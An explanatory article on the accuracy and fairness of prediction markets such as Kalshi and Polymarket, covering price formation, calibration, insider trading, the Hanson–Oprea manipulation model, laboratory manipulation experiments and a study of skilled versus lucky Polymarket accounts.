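# Accuracy and fairness in prediction markets: what gameable markets do to forecasts

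## How prediction market prices form and how they can be judged

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on a future event, such as an election or next month's inflation figure. People read a contract's price as an estimate of the event's probability. Academics at the University of Iowa opened a well-known early example, the Iowa Electronic Markets, in the late 1980s for teaching, with modest stakes. The two big exchanges in 2026 are Kalshi, which operates under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (the US regulator of futures and similar contracts), and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. They handle billions of dollars of trades a month, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026).

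Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has argued for prediction markets for nearly forty years, wants to judge them by their prices. In a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006), he wrote that whoever creates a market to inform a decision wants the most accurate prices, on the most valuable topics, at the lowest cost, and should compare the result with what experts, committees or polls would have delivered, not with perfection. Hanson therefore thinks markets should welcome insiders, people whose job or official post gives them non-public knowledge. "You want them trading," he told Roytburg (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*.

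Some bettors will leave once they know that better-informed people are also betting. Hanson granted this in the Cato Institute podcast interview *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, but he was content to have fewer bettors if prices were more accurate. He said that rules against insider trading in stocks come from regulators who cared more about getting many people to buy shares than about accurate share prices. *Mantic Monday*, a column in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, similarly describes insider trading as "bad for traders, but good for information-seekers".

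Critics answer that the bargain is worse than it looks. Bettors who leave take their money and sometimes their knowledge with them, and a payout that rewards knowing a secret equally rewards rigging the event. People who never placed a bet can also get hurt, for example when the secret is military. Who is right depends partly on the facts of particular markets and partly on how prices form.

### Contracts, quotes and probabilities

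The Yes side of an event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens, and the No side pays $1 if it doesn't. On blockchain exchanges, a trader can lock up $1 and receive one Yes contract and one No contract, exactly one of which will pay (Gebele and Matthes, *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, 2026). The two prices should therefore add up to about $1, and selling Yes at 60 cents amounts to buying No at 40 cents.

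Kalshi and Polymarket both match traders through an order book, a list of current offers to buy and sell. The highest offer to buy is the bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the ask. In an example from Polymarket's documentation, the bid is 34 cents and the ask is 40 cents. Polymarket displays the midpoint, 37 percent, but someone who wants to trade immediately will pay 40 cents to buy or receive 34 cents to sell. When the gap is wider than 10 cents, Polymarket instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be out of date.

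Many of the standing offers come from market makers, people or programs that stand ready to buy and sell at posted prices and hope to earn the gap. A trader who accepts a posted price is a taker. A market maker's main risk is adverse selection, which occurs when some takers accept an offer because they know more than the person who made it. *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) models this risk. In a simplified version, each event has a 50 percent chance of happening, and one trader in ten already knows the result. The other nine are noise traders, whose trades carry no information and who are assumed to buy or sell at random. Out of every 100 purchases, 10 come from people who know that the event will happen, and about half of the other 90 are right by luck, so Yes pays in 55 cases. A market maker therefore loses money on average by asking less than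 55 cents or, by the same reasoning, bidding more than 45. If three traders in ten know the result, those limits become 65 and 35.

In the full model, noise traders respond to the gap between quotes. When the gap is wide, only the keenest of them keep trading, which raises the share of informed traders and widens the gap further. Too much informed trading can leave $1 and zero as the only break-even quotes, and trade then stops. When trading costs are high, it takes less informed trading to reach that point. This is the theoretical basis for the complaint that insiders drive people away, although a few insiders make betting more expensive without ending it.

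Even with a narrow gap, a price is only roughly a probability, partly because it balances the money on each side rather than averaging opinions. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who disagree, are indifferent to risk, and each spend the same budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. The price then settles at 60 cents when 60 percent of them think the event more than 60 percent likely. It would be the same whether those traders thought the event 61 percent or 99 percent likely. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that in a broad class of models the price is usually close to the average belief. How close depends on how much traders dislike risk and how widely their beliefs vary.

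Another reason is that traders have to wait for their money. For months in 2025, the No side of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year traded at around 96 cents. Few of the traders can have believed there was a 4 percent chance of a return. A buyer at 96 cents earns about 4.2 percent if No pays, but has to lock up the money for most of a year, when it could have earned something elsewhere. Gebele and Matthes write the price as the probability multiplied by a discount, which grows with the wait until settlement. Near-certain contracts look cheaper the further off their settlement is, and on Polymarket data up to the end of 2025, correcting for the discount removed between 48 and 88 percent of this pattern. Much of what looks like bad forecasting at long range is therefore a discount for waiting, which exchanges can shrink by paying interest on the locked money,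 as Kalshi does.

### Who pays, and why anyone trades

Suppose a buyer pays 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event with a 50 percent chance happens. The contract is worth 50 cents on average, so the buyer can expect to lose 10 cents. The person on the other side, who in effect paid 40 cents for something worth 50, can expect to gain 10 cents. Before fees, all traders' gains and losses add up to zero, and after fees the traders as a group lose money. Trading can produce a better forecast, and, as Hanson observed in the Cato Institute interview, most people who use the forecast pay little or nothing for it.

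A casual trader can lose money to an insider even at a price that matches the public evidence. Suppose that evidence supports a 50 percent chance, and the casual trader sells Yes at 50 cents to somebody who knows that the event will happen. The casual trader is certain to lose 50 cents, even though the public evidence could not have revealed any mistake.

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves that, under certain conditions, private information gives nobody a reason to trade. It begins with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and must decide whether to speculate on it. The theorem assumes that everyone dislikes risk, agrees on how to interpret a given piece of evidence, and has already made the trades that suit their needs, such as insurance against a bad harvest. It also assumes common knowledge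 that both sides find the proposed trade acceptable, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The only motive left for offering a bet is the hope that it is favourable, so the other side's willingness to accept suggests that it is not.

In one of their examples, two people each see part of the evidence, and each comes to think that a different outcome is two-thirds likely. If they reason no further, they bet at even odds and both expect to win. But each can work out when the other would refuse the bet, rule out those situations, and then realize that the other is doing the same. This leaves only the case where the true odds are fifty-fifty, and anyone even slightly averse to risk would refuse that bet. The economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who would not join any club that would have him as a member.

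In the model, prices still move to reflect the news, but nobody profits from having it first. This is a problem when information takes money or effort to get. *ForesightFlow* (2026) applies an argument from the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz to prediction markets. If prices already reflected all information, nobody would profit from research, so nobody would do it. A working market therefore needs people who trade for reasons other than information, and whose losses pay the informed traders.

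Wolfers and Zitzewitz list entertainment, overconfidence and hedging (insuring oneself against the event) as possible reasons people trade, though they thought prediction markets were too small for much hedging. On TradeSports, a betting exchange of the time, people traded heavily on the presidential election, the fate of Saddam Hussein and *American Idol*, but a contract on whether there would be a Palestinian state by 2005 drew little interest. The pattern has lasted, with sports making up roughly 90 percent of Kalshi's volume by Asterisk's figure. The money that attracts informed traders is therefore in the markets people enjoy, which are often not the ones where a forecast would be useful.

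In *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2007), Hanson is less worried about volume because he thinks a prediction market needs only enough trading to tempt a few people who know something relevant. Yet in the Cato interview he also says that more uninformed traders attract more informed ones and so make prices more accurate, which is in tension with his lack of concern about uninformed traders leaving. The two claims are easiest to reconcile for insiders, who already have their knowledge and will trade for a modest gain. Someone who must spend weeks on research needs a larger potential profit. A market that loses its casual traders may therefore keep insiders' information but lose information that takes research to find.

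### Measuring accuracy

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If prices are well calibrated, about 70 percent of contracts trading at 70 cents should pay out. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration depends on the topic and the time left. Political prices are too close to 50 percent. On Kalshi, a political contract at 70 cents a week before the result corresponds to a probability of about 83 percent, which Le calculates by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by a fitted factor of 1.83. Weather prices in the last two days are too extreme. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that Kalshi's sports prices were close to perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life and became less well calibrated as the end approached.

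Forecasts can be well calibrated but useless, though. About 38 percent of the resolved Kalshi contracts in Le's data ended in Yes. Someone who had quoted 38 percent for every one of them would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used those forecasts to tell which contracts were more likely to end in Yes.

The Brier score measures forecast accuracy as the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.3 squared, or 0.09, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. If it does not happen, the 70 percent forecast scores 0.49, and the 50 percent forecast still scores 0.25. When events of this sort happen 70 percent of the time, a forecaster who always says 70 percent averages 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 from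 always saying 50 percent.

A score taken at the close doesn't measure how early the forecast was right. A market that sits at 50 percent for a month and jumps to 95 an hour before the announcement gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0025 if the event happens, but the accurate forecast comes too late for anyone to act on it. Hanson holds that information is valuable when it affects decisions, and by that test some of the accuracy that insiders supply is worth very little. For example, Roytburg mentions that market prices revealed Lady Gaga's surprise appearance at the 2026 Super Bowl a day in advance.

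Low trading costs do not make a market accurate. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found that Polymarket markets with wider gaps between bid and ask prices had lower forecast errors. The paper's explanation is that niche markets with wide gaps attract specialists and few casual bettors. If so, the wide gap reflects who trades there, and an exchange would not improve accuracy by widening it on purpose.

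### What people mean by fair

People who call a prediction market unfair may be making any of four complaints, and fixing one problem may not fix the others.

Stock-market rules are based on the ideal of equal access to information, under which no one trades on facts that the other side had no way to learn. Even stock markets fall well short of this ideal. Hanson cites an estimate that company insiders who report their trades, as the law requires, still earn about 0.4 percent a month more than the market.

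Bettors can have equal information and still face intolerable expected losses. Every lottery buyer, for example, has the same information and a terrible expected return. Hanson gives casual bettors the advice given to poker players, which is to look for the fool at the table and leave if they can't find one, because then they are the fool. He sees those who stay and lose as adults taking their own risks, like people who pursue acting careers at hopeless odds. The advice is sound but hard to follow on an exchange, where bettors see a price and a quantity but not who they are trading against.

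A prediction market can also be judged by whether it settles bets honestly, since somebody has to declare what happened. Polymarket uses an outside system called UMA, in which anyone may propose the result. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal stands, and disputes can go to a vote. A trader who was right about what happened but loses the vote can still complain of unfairness, however much the market's accuracy improves.

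The last complaint comes from people outside the market. In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged a US soldier with using classified intelligence to bet on the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Hanson accepts that organisations may keep some secrets, but he wants markets to face the same rules as the press. In his post *Treat Info Institutions Alike* he argues that anyone who would ban officials from trading, for fear of leaks, should also ban them from talking to reporters. Ryan Bourne, the Cato interviewer, raised an objection that he credited to the economist Alvin Roth. A foreign government can watch a price and react, and the price may give it a more precise warning than a newspaper leak would. Hanson replied that governments make the same argument for silencing journalists. His reply shows that the two cases are alike in kind, but not whether a price does more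 damage.

Most studies measure accuracy but not traders' losses. Dalen (2026), in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, proposes scoring markets on both, along with ease of trading, how quickly prices absorb news, and whether related prices agree. The worry is that professional market makers may narrow the gap between buying and selling prices on quiet days while slow traders fare worse when an inflation figure comes out. In Dalen's simulation, more professional trading cuts the average gap from 6.9 to 6.0 cents and barely changes the Brier score (0.229 before, 0.231 after). During news shocks, trading costs rise from 11.2 to 11.5 for small, slow takers and fall from 10.4 to 8.9 for informed traders. Dalen built these results into the simulation to test the method, so they are not evidence about Kalshi or Polymarket, but they show how a market could score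 well on accuracy while serving some of its traders badly.

### Four ways to game a market

"Gaming" covers at least four activities that affect the price in different ways. In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, the law professors Macey and Enriques (2026) similarly distinguish between insider trading, manipulation and contracts that invite corruption.

Trading on better information is the mildest form of gaming, and much of the dispute is about whether it counts as gaming at all. An informed trader may have built a better weather model or read a confidential memo. Both kinds of trade look the same in the order book and move the price towards the truth.

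Price manipulation means trading in order to move the price. Bourne's example is a billionaire who wants a bill in Congress to fail and bets heavily that it will, hoping lawmakers will see the odds and give up. The billionaire expects to lose money on the bets and treats the loss as a lobbying expense. Hanson thinks such attempts make prices more accurate on average, because they attract people who want to take the other side.

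Outcome manipulation means acting on the event, or on the source that decides the result, to make a bet win. Hanson, in his chapter in Hahn and Tetlock, calls the harmful kind sabotage, and in 2006 he knew of no one who had profited from it through financial markets. The closest case he found was Roger Duronio, a PaineWebber employee who in 2002 put $20,000 into options that would pay if the company's share price fell, and then set off a destructive program on a thousand of its computers. The attack did $3 million in damage, but the share price didn't fall and the police soon caught him. Event contracts can make manipulation easier, because many of them depend on something that one person controls. Roth, in *Playing dirty on Polymarket* (2026), separates bets on what you or someone close to you will do from bets on a measurement you can control. The two are close in practice. Bourne cites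 a story about a White House teleprompter operator who made around $100,000 by betting on the contents of speeches he had seen in advance, and who could also have tried to add a word to a speech.

Traders can exploit a market's rules without having inside information or influencing events. Suppose a contract pays out if one team "beats" another but doesn't mention extra time. A trader who knows how the exchange settles such cases can profit from everyone who assumed otherwise. The price can then be an excellent forecast of the payout and still mislead anyone who wanted to know about the match. Traders can also exploit payments for trading. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that if an exchange rewards each trade, people may trade only for the reward.

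## The Hanson–Oprea model: how a manipulator can improve a price

Hanson's belief that attempts to manipulate a price tend to make it more accurate comes from a model he developed with the economist Ryan Oprea. In the model a manipulator is, in effect, a rich bettor whose careless bets attract informed traders. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adapts an older model of stock trading in which one informed trader hides among people who trade at random. On its own, the older model doesn't imply that more random trading improves prices.

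### One round of trading

The model in Kyle (1985), *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, has three kinds of participants. One informed trader knows what the contract is worth. Kyle calls this trader an insider, but the mathematics is the same however the trader learned the value. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see the total of everyone's orders, but not who placed each one, and then set a price and take the other side. On Kalshi and Polymarket, market makers post quotes before orders arrive, but they face the same problem. In Kyle's model, competition forces market makers to set the price at their best estimate of the contract's value, so they break even on average.

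The contract's value is v. For an event contract, v can be the probability that a thorough researcher would arrive at. Before trading, everyone else knows only that v has an average of p₀, say 50 cents, and a standard deviation of σv, which measures how far v typically lies from that average. The noise traders' net purchases, u, have an average of zero and a standard deviation of σu. Both v and u follow bell curves, and they are independent of each other.

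Suppose the market makers raise the price by λ for every share of net purchases. If the informed trader buys x shares, the price will be

p = p₀ + λ(x + u).

The informed trader chooses x without seeing u but expects it to average zero, so the expected profit is (v − p₀ − λx)x. A larger trade earns a profit on more shares but a smaller profit on each. The best choice is x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), which on average moves the price halfway from p₀ to v.

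The market makers, for their part, need a λ that makes the price right on average, given the orders they see. Write β for 1/(2λ), the number of shares that the informed trader buys per dollar of mispricing. Total orders are then β(v − p₀) + u, and the best estimate of v rises with each extra share ordered by the covariance of v with total orders divided by the variance of total orders:

λ = βσv² / (β²σv² + σu²).

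Substituting 1/(2λ) for β and solving gives λ = σv/(2σu). Each share traded therefore moves the price more when the asset's value is more uncertain, and less when there is more noise trading to hide informed orders.

With the best choice of x, the informed trader earns (v − p₀)²/(4λ), which averages σvσu/2. The noise traders lose this amount on average, since the market makers break even. At this λ, the informed trader's orders have the same variance as the noise, so half of the variance in total orders is information. Seeing the total orders halves the variance of v to σv²/2.

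The amount of noise, σu, does not appear in σv²/2. If the noise doubles, the informed trader bets twice as much and the market makers move the price half as far per share, so the price is exactly as accurate as before. The informed trader's profit doubles. Repeated trading doesn't change this. In Kyle's continuous-trading version, all of the private information reaches the price by the end, at a steady rate, whatever the level of noise. So more noise trading can improve accuracy only if the larger profit attracts somebody who would otherwise have stayed out, or pays for better research.

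### When noise pays for research

Suppose, for example, that σv is $0.20 and σu is 1,000 shares. Then λ is $0.0001, so net purchases of 100 shares raise the price by one cent. If research shows that a contract priced at 50 cents is worth 70 cents, the informed trader buys 1,000 shares and expects to pay 60 cents each and make $100. The average profit across all possible values of v is also $100.

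Now suppose the research costs $150. Nobody will do it for $100. The market makers know this, so they learn nothing from orders and leave the price at 50 cents, with the full variance of 0.04.

If the noise doubles to 2,000 shares, the informed trader can buy 2,000 shares in the same situation, still at an expected 60 cents, and make $200. That is $50 more than the research costs, so the research is now worth doing. The variance falls to 0.02, and the market's average Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.23, compared with 0.21 for a forecaster with all of the research. The noise traders, who had been losing nothing on average, now lose $200 between them, which pays for the research and the informed trader's $50 gain. Doubling the noise again would raise the trading profit to $400 but would not make the price more accurate unless it drew in a second researcher or paid for deeper research.

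The example relies on research being all or nothing. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, let people enter more gradually and got a different answer. In their model, many traders can each pay a fixed cost to learn part of what an asset will return, and the rest try to infer it from the price. They can't infer it exactly because random changes in the asset's supply add noise to the price. People keep buying information until those who have paid are no better off than those who haven't.

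More noise attracts more informed traders in this model, but the price ends up exactly as informative as before, a result Grossman and Stiglitz called "remarkable". For a given number of informed traders, extra noise makes the price less revealing, so information becomes more valuable and more people pay for it. They stop when the remaining advantage is worth only what the information costs. How informative the price is at that point depends on the cost and quality of the information and on how much traders dislike risk, but not on the amount of noise.

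*Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model* (Viswanathan and Xing, 2026) gives Hanson's argument more support. It keeps Kyle's single informed trader but lets the trader choose how precise a signal to buy, at a higher cost for more precision. When there is more noise, the trader buys a more precise signal. The final price is then more accurate, because in this version it reflects all of the trader's private information. The result covers contracts with only two possible payouts. When both payouts are equally likely, doubling the noise has the same effect on the trader's final estimate as halving the cost of information.

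The effect of noise also depends on the informed trader's attitude to risk. Kyle noted that noise would no longer be harmless if the informed trader were risk averse, since such a trader doesn't double a bet just because the market has room for it. Kyle, Ou-Yang and Wei found in *A Model of Portfolio Delegation and Strategic Trading* that more noise makes prices more informative when the informed portfolio manager is fairly tolerant of risk and less informative when the manager is averse to it. Whether bad bettors improve prices therefore depends on the traders who bet against them, particularly on how easily those traders can learn more and how much they are willing to stake.

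Real prediction markets do seem to divide into informed and noise traders, as Kyle described. In *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022) studied a forecasting market that ran for a year and a half and paid out about $105,000. They identified traders who behaved as Kyle's informed trader should, by pushing the price back towards their own earlier estimate whenever it had moved away. This test didn't require the estimates to be accurate, but these traders' trades made prices better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't, and bigger trades helped more. Everyone else's big trades made prices worse, as random trades would. The informed group also changed with the topic. The trader who qualified most often did so in 64 markets but not in 42 others. These results support Kyle's account of how a price forms, but they don't show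 that more noise would have led to more research.

### Adding the manipulator

Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator, a trader who cares about profits but also wants the price to be near some target. The manipulator's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the price and the target, so missing by 10 cents is four times as bad as missing by 5. The other traders know the manipulator exists and roughly what the target is, but not its exact value. In this model, the average target has no effect on prices, and greater uncertainty about the target can make them more accurate.

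The manipulator's average target doesn't affect the price, because everyone allows for it. In the one-round model above, after the noise has doubled, 100 shares move the price by half a cent. Suppose a manipulator joins that market and everyone expects 2,000 shares of buying from them. The market makers subtract 2,000 from the total before they draw any conclusion from it, so the expected purchases don't move the price. But a manipulator with a known bias has to keep buying to stop the price from falling. If the 2,000 purchases failed to arrive, the market makers would take the shortfall for bad news and lower the price by 10 cents.

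The market makers can't subtract the part of the manipulator's trading that they didn't foresee. The manipulator may want a higher or lower price than they guessed, and so buy more or fewer shares than they expected. If the manipulator's target price is unrelated to the contract's true value, these surprises are more noise. In the original example, the noise had a standard deviation of 1,000 shares and research wasn't worthwhile. Adding a manipulator whose orders vary around their expected level with a standard deviation of 1,732 shares raises the combined standard deviation to 2,000 shares, because independent variances add. The informed trader's profit rises from $100 to $200, which covers the $150 cost of research, so the trader does the research and the variance of the price's error falls by half.

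On average, the manipulator loses $150 of the $200 and the ordinary noise traders lose the other $50. With an informed trader and no manipulator, the noise traders would have lost $100. The manipulator reduces their losses by making each order move the price less, but they are still worse off than when nobody had done any research.

If the informed trader is an insider who already knows the answer, the manipulator doesn't make the price more accurate. In the one-round model, half of the variance remains with or without the manipulator, whose losses just go to the insider. The larger profit might still tempt an insider who would otherwise have stayed out for fear of getting caught, but it would be odd for an exchange to rely on that.

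Hanson made this argument in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post answering the commentator Matt Yglesias, who had raised much the same worry as Bourne's billionaire example, but with coal and oil companies betting on a climate market. Hanson distinguishes between a particular attempt at manipulation and the possibility of attempts. When other traders mistake a manipulator's order for information, the price does move the wrong way. In the example, buying 1,732 shares more than expected raises the price by almost 9 cents. But averaged over everything the manipulator might have wanted, the price is closer to the truth than it would be in a market that nobody cared to manipulate. One of the post's readers asked how an insider could ever move a price if a manipulator couldn't. In the model both move it by the same amount per share, because nobody can tell them apart.

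Better accuracy on average helps a company that consults hundreds of prices a year more than it helps a legislature voting once on one bill. The legislature relies on a single price, on the question where somebody had the strongest reason to interfere.

### What the result depends on

Hanson wrote in the same post that the theory is not "an absolute guarantee". It could fail if the other traders misjudge the manipulator's average aim. If they expect no bias and the manipulator buys 2,000 shares on average, the price in the example will be 10 cents too high on average, which cancels half the accuracy gained from the research. An unexpected bias of 4,000 shares would leave the price less accurate than with no research. Traders may have no idea which way an anonymous account leans, though they can plausibly guess for an oil company.

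The informed traders also need enough money. In the model they have no budget limits and don't mind risk, so they can always match the manipulator. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates markets where this isn't guaranteed, and one large biased bettor trades among people who partly follow the price. The bettor could shift prices for a time, roughly in proportion to their share of the market's money. The distortion was bigger and lasted longer when the others copied the price and were slow to learn. Field experiments are needed to show how fast real bettors correct a false price.

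The manipulator's target must also be unrelated to the truth. This is the case for a politician who always wants to look popular, but not for someone who knows the answer and wants to hide it. That person sells when the contract is worth more and buys when it is worth less. These orders are the opposite of an informed trader's, so they cancel information instead of just adding noise. Chen and Kash likewise found, in a theoretical model, that a market can fail to reveal what a trader knows when the trader's outside reward is large enough.

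Finally, the manipulator must have no control over the outcome. The theory doesn't apply to someone who can make the outcome match the false price, for example by trading the asset whose price decides the payout, as in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right price and can measure how far a manipulator moves the market from it. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes an early test that Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter reported in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006). The asset paid one of three amounts. The experimenters ruled out one wrong amount for half of the traders and the other wrong amount for the rest. No trader knew the true amount, but any two from different halves could have worked it out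 together. In the sessions without manipulators, prices indicated the true amount, as they had in a similar experiment from 1988.

In the manipulation sessions, some traders received an extra payment that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push it up. Everyone knew the direction of the bias, and the other traders allowed for it. The manipulation had no effect on accuracy, as the theory predicts when the manipulator's average target is known.

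In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (2007), Oprea, Porter and colleagues made the test harder by adding observers who could not trade and had to guess the asset's value from the market. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader had a private signal that was right two times in three. Manipulators earned a bonus that depended on the share of observers who guessed a target value, which the experimenters chose without regard to the true value. Prices combined the signals only partially, but observers still guessed better than chance, and they did no worse when manipulators were trying to fool them.

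Deck and colleagues then tried to build a manipulator strong enough to break the market. They kept the same kind of asset and signals and used eight traders. One signal pointing to 100 justifies a price of 67, while six out of eight justify 94, so the market isn't much use unless it combines the signals. Forecasters watched the trading and divided a budget between the two outcomes, under a payment rule that let them show how confident they were.

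In 16 of the manipulation session's 20 rounds, a manipulator joined the market. This person knew the true value and had four times as much money as each trader, or a third of all the money in the market. They earned nothing from trading and instead received up to $12.50 a round, depending only on how much the forecasters put on the wrong outcome.

The manipulation worked. Without manipulators, the correlation between a round's average price and the best estimate from all eight signals was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It was 0.59 in a session where the traders simply had more cash, and 0.02 in the manipulation session. Experienced forecasters did no better than guessing, and inexperienced ones did worse, with a correlation of −0.51 between their bets and the truth. Manipulators sometimes kept the price flat instead of pushing it the wrong way. In one round, a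 manipulator did this by accepting other people's offers as they appeared, taking part in more than 80 percent of the trades. On average, prices in manipulated rounds stayed within about 8 points of 50, compared with 16 in the others.

Deck's manipulators succeeded where earlier ones had failed, but they differed from them in several ways. The earlier manipulators paid for their own trading losses, and because several of them shared the same goal, each had a reason to leave the expensive trades to the others. Deck's manipulators worked alone and could lose money freely. They were also more skilled, since the experimenters picked them from traders in an earlier session, favouring those who had earned the most, and set them against beginners. And they knew the truth and wanted to conceal it, which breaks the condition that the target be unrelated to the value. Because all of these things changed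 together, the experiment can't show which of them made the manipulation succeed. The session with extra cash rules out only the amount of money by itself as the cause.

The theory also had little chance to work in these laboratories, because traders received their signals free and could not buy better ones, and nobody could join from outside when there was money to be made. The 2006 and 2007 experiments therefore support the claim that manipulators often do no harm, but they couldn't test whether manipulators improve prices. Deck's result also comes from a market closed to newcomers. On an open exchange, a single account that held a third of the money and didn't mind losing it would attract opponents, though perhaps not within the three minutes each round lasted.

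In Hanson's model, the manipulator's losses pay for everyone else's research, but in two experiments the manipulators profited. Deck and colleagues (2013) found that their manipulators made money in almost 70 percent of rounds without trying to, while the ordinary traders lost 9 percent on average. Knowing the answer was profitable even for traders whose main aim was to hide it. A 2010 experiment by Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz, which Deck and colleagues summarize, had a similar outcome with an uninformed manipulator, a computer program that bought early and sold late regardless of profit. In some conditions the program raised the average price but not the final one, and it made money while the human traders lost.

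In the manipulated markets, manipulators took part in 57 percent of trades but placed only 22 percent of the offers to buy or sell. The number of offers to buy minus the number of offers to sell still predicted the true value after the average price had stopped doing so, and the forecasters who earned the most were the ones who used this difference. Unusually heavy trading was also a sign of manipulation, with about 26 trades in a manipulated round against 16 in the others. Deck and colleagues wondered whether a cleverer manipulator, knowing that people trusted the offers, would fake those too.

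Manipulators can also do damage without changing the price. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which participants playing managers chose a policy after watching a market. The managers underused the information that prices still contained when manipulators were present. They also trusted the market less and chose worse policies when they suspected manipulation but there was none. Hanson judges a forecast by whether it improves decisions, and by that standard a price with a good Brier score still fails if nobody believes it.

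## Polymarket, 2023–2025: who supplies the information and who pays

Polymarket's blockchain publicly records every trade and the account that made it, so researchers can look for Kyle's informed traders and noise traders on a working exchange. In *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), Roberto Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo and Howard Kung of London Business School and Theis Ingerslev Jensen of Yale examined about $13.76 billion of trading by 1.72 million accounts from 2023 to 2025. They concluded that about 3 percent of the accounts are responsible for most of the accuracy of prices. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram says that the majority produce most of the trading volume without improving accuracy, and that "their losses fund the informed minority".

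That fits Hanson's view that a market needs a few people who know something and enough others to pay them. It also fits the critics' complaint that ordinary customers pay for forecasts that mainly benefit other people. Both readings depend on how well the study separates skill from luck.

### Telling skill from luck

Among 1.72 million accounts, some will make a fortune by chance, so Gomez-Cram and colleagues compared each account with randomized versions of itself. They kept each trade's contract, price, size and time but chose at random whether it was a purchase or a sale. If they reversed one trade, they reversed all of the account's trades on the same event, because buying "Trump wins" and selling "Harris wins" is effectively one bet. An account counted as skilled if fewer than 5 percent of its 10,000 random versions did as well as the real one. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow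 Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes this procedure. The data covered 210,322 markets, which belonged to 98,906 events according to The Jerusalem Post.

Suppose an account buys 100 contracts at 50 cents on each of ten events. It makes or loses $50 each time, and reversing a trade turns a gain into an equal loss. If the account is right nine times, it makes $400. An account trading in random directions would make at least that much only if it were right nine or more times, which happens about 1.1 percent of the time, so the first account counts as skilled. If it is right eight times, it makes $300, but random trading would do at least that well 5.5 percent of the time, so the account counts as lucky.

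Suppose another account makes $1,000 on one event, wins $10 on each of five others and loses $10 on each of five more. Its profit is much larger, but about 31 percent of the redraws match or beat it, because the big bet wins half the time, so this account is also classed as lucky.

By this test, 54,477 accounts (3.14 percent) were skilled winners, and 6.4 percent were unskilled losers, who did worse than almost all of their random versions. Luck could explain the results of nearly all the rest, both those that made money (29 percent of all accounts) and those that lost it (61.4 percent). The study put market makers, about 0.1 percent of accounts, in a separate group.

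The 3.14 percent figure is hard to interpret by itself. Up to 5 percent of people betting at random would pass a test like this. But the 54,477 accounts that passed are 3.14 percent of practically all accounts, including those that traded in fewer than ten events, too few for the test to detect skill reliably. The share must be higher among accounts with longer records.

Repeating the test gives better evidence. Gomez-Cram and colleagues identified skilled accounts using some of the events, then tested them on others set aside at random. Of the skilled accounts, 44 percent passed again, compared with at most 5 percent expected from luck alone. Nechepurenko notes that studies of skilled mutual-fund managers put the figure at roughly 10 percent.

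However, if the test works as Nechepurenko describes it, an account can pass repeatedly without knowing anything. Suppose a trader buys ten contracts at 95 cents, each on an event that really is 95 percent likely. All ten will pay out about 60 percent of the time. If the direction of each trade were chosen at random, all ten would gain only once in 1,024 tries, so the test would count the trader as skilled. The trader would then have a 60 percent chance of passing again with ten more such contracts. *Study: You Are Almost Certainly Not Making Money At Polymarket* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that 63 percent of trades are at similarly extreme prices, below 10 cents or above 90.

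Someone who bought No at 96 cents in the market on whether Jesus would return, in effect earning interest, would get the same credit. So would an arbitrageur who buys Yes and No for less than $1 in total and profits whatever happens. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an estimate of about $40 million in profits from arbitrage and similar strategies on these markets. Arbitrage keeps prices consistent with each other, but it doesn't require any information about whether the event will happen.

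### Do skilled trades improve the forecast?

The net buying of these accounts predicted both the next change in price and the final outcome, which is a stronger reason to think that some of them are informed. Buying favourites at fair prices wouldn't predict the next price change. Gomez-Cram adds that these accounts react to news immediately and make prices more accurate throughout a market's life. This evidence is most convincing when researchers choose the accounts on one set of events and follow them on another, because accounts chosen for having been right will always seem to have foreseen those results.

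*Whether Is Not When* (2026) found much less skill. It splits the profit from 9.3 million Polymarket trades into profit from being right about whether an event would happen and profit from being right about when. Almost no account had real skill at predicting whether. Of the 13,241 accounts with a long enough record, 1.4 to 3.8 percent had real skill at predicting when. Of the accounts identified as skilled on the earlier half of the data, 22.5 percent still did significantly well on the later half, compared with 9 percent of other accounts. This is a harder test than setting events aside at random, because a method that works for only one season can pass on other events from the same season.

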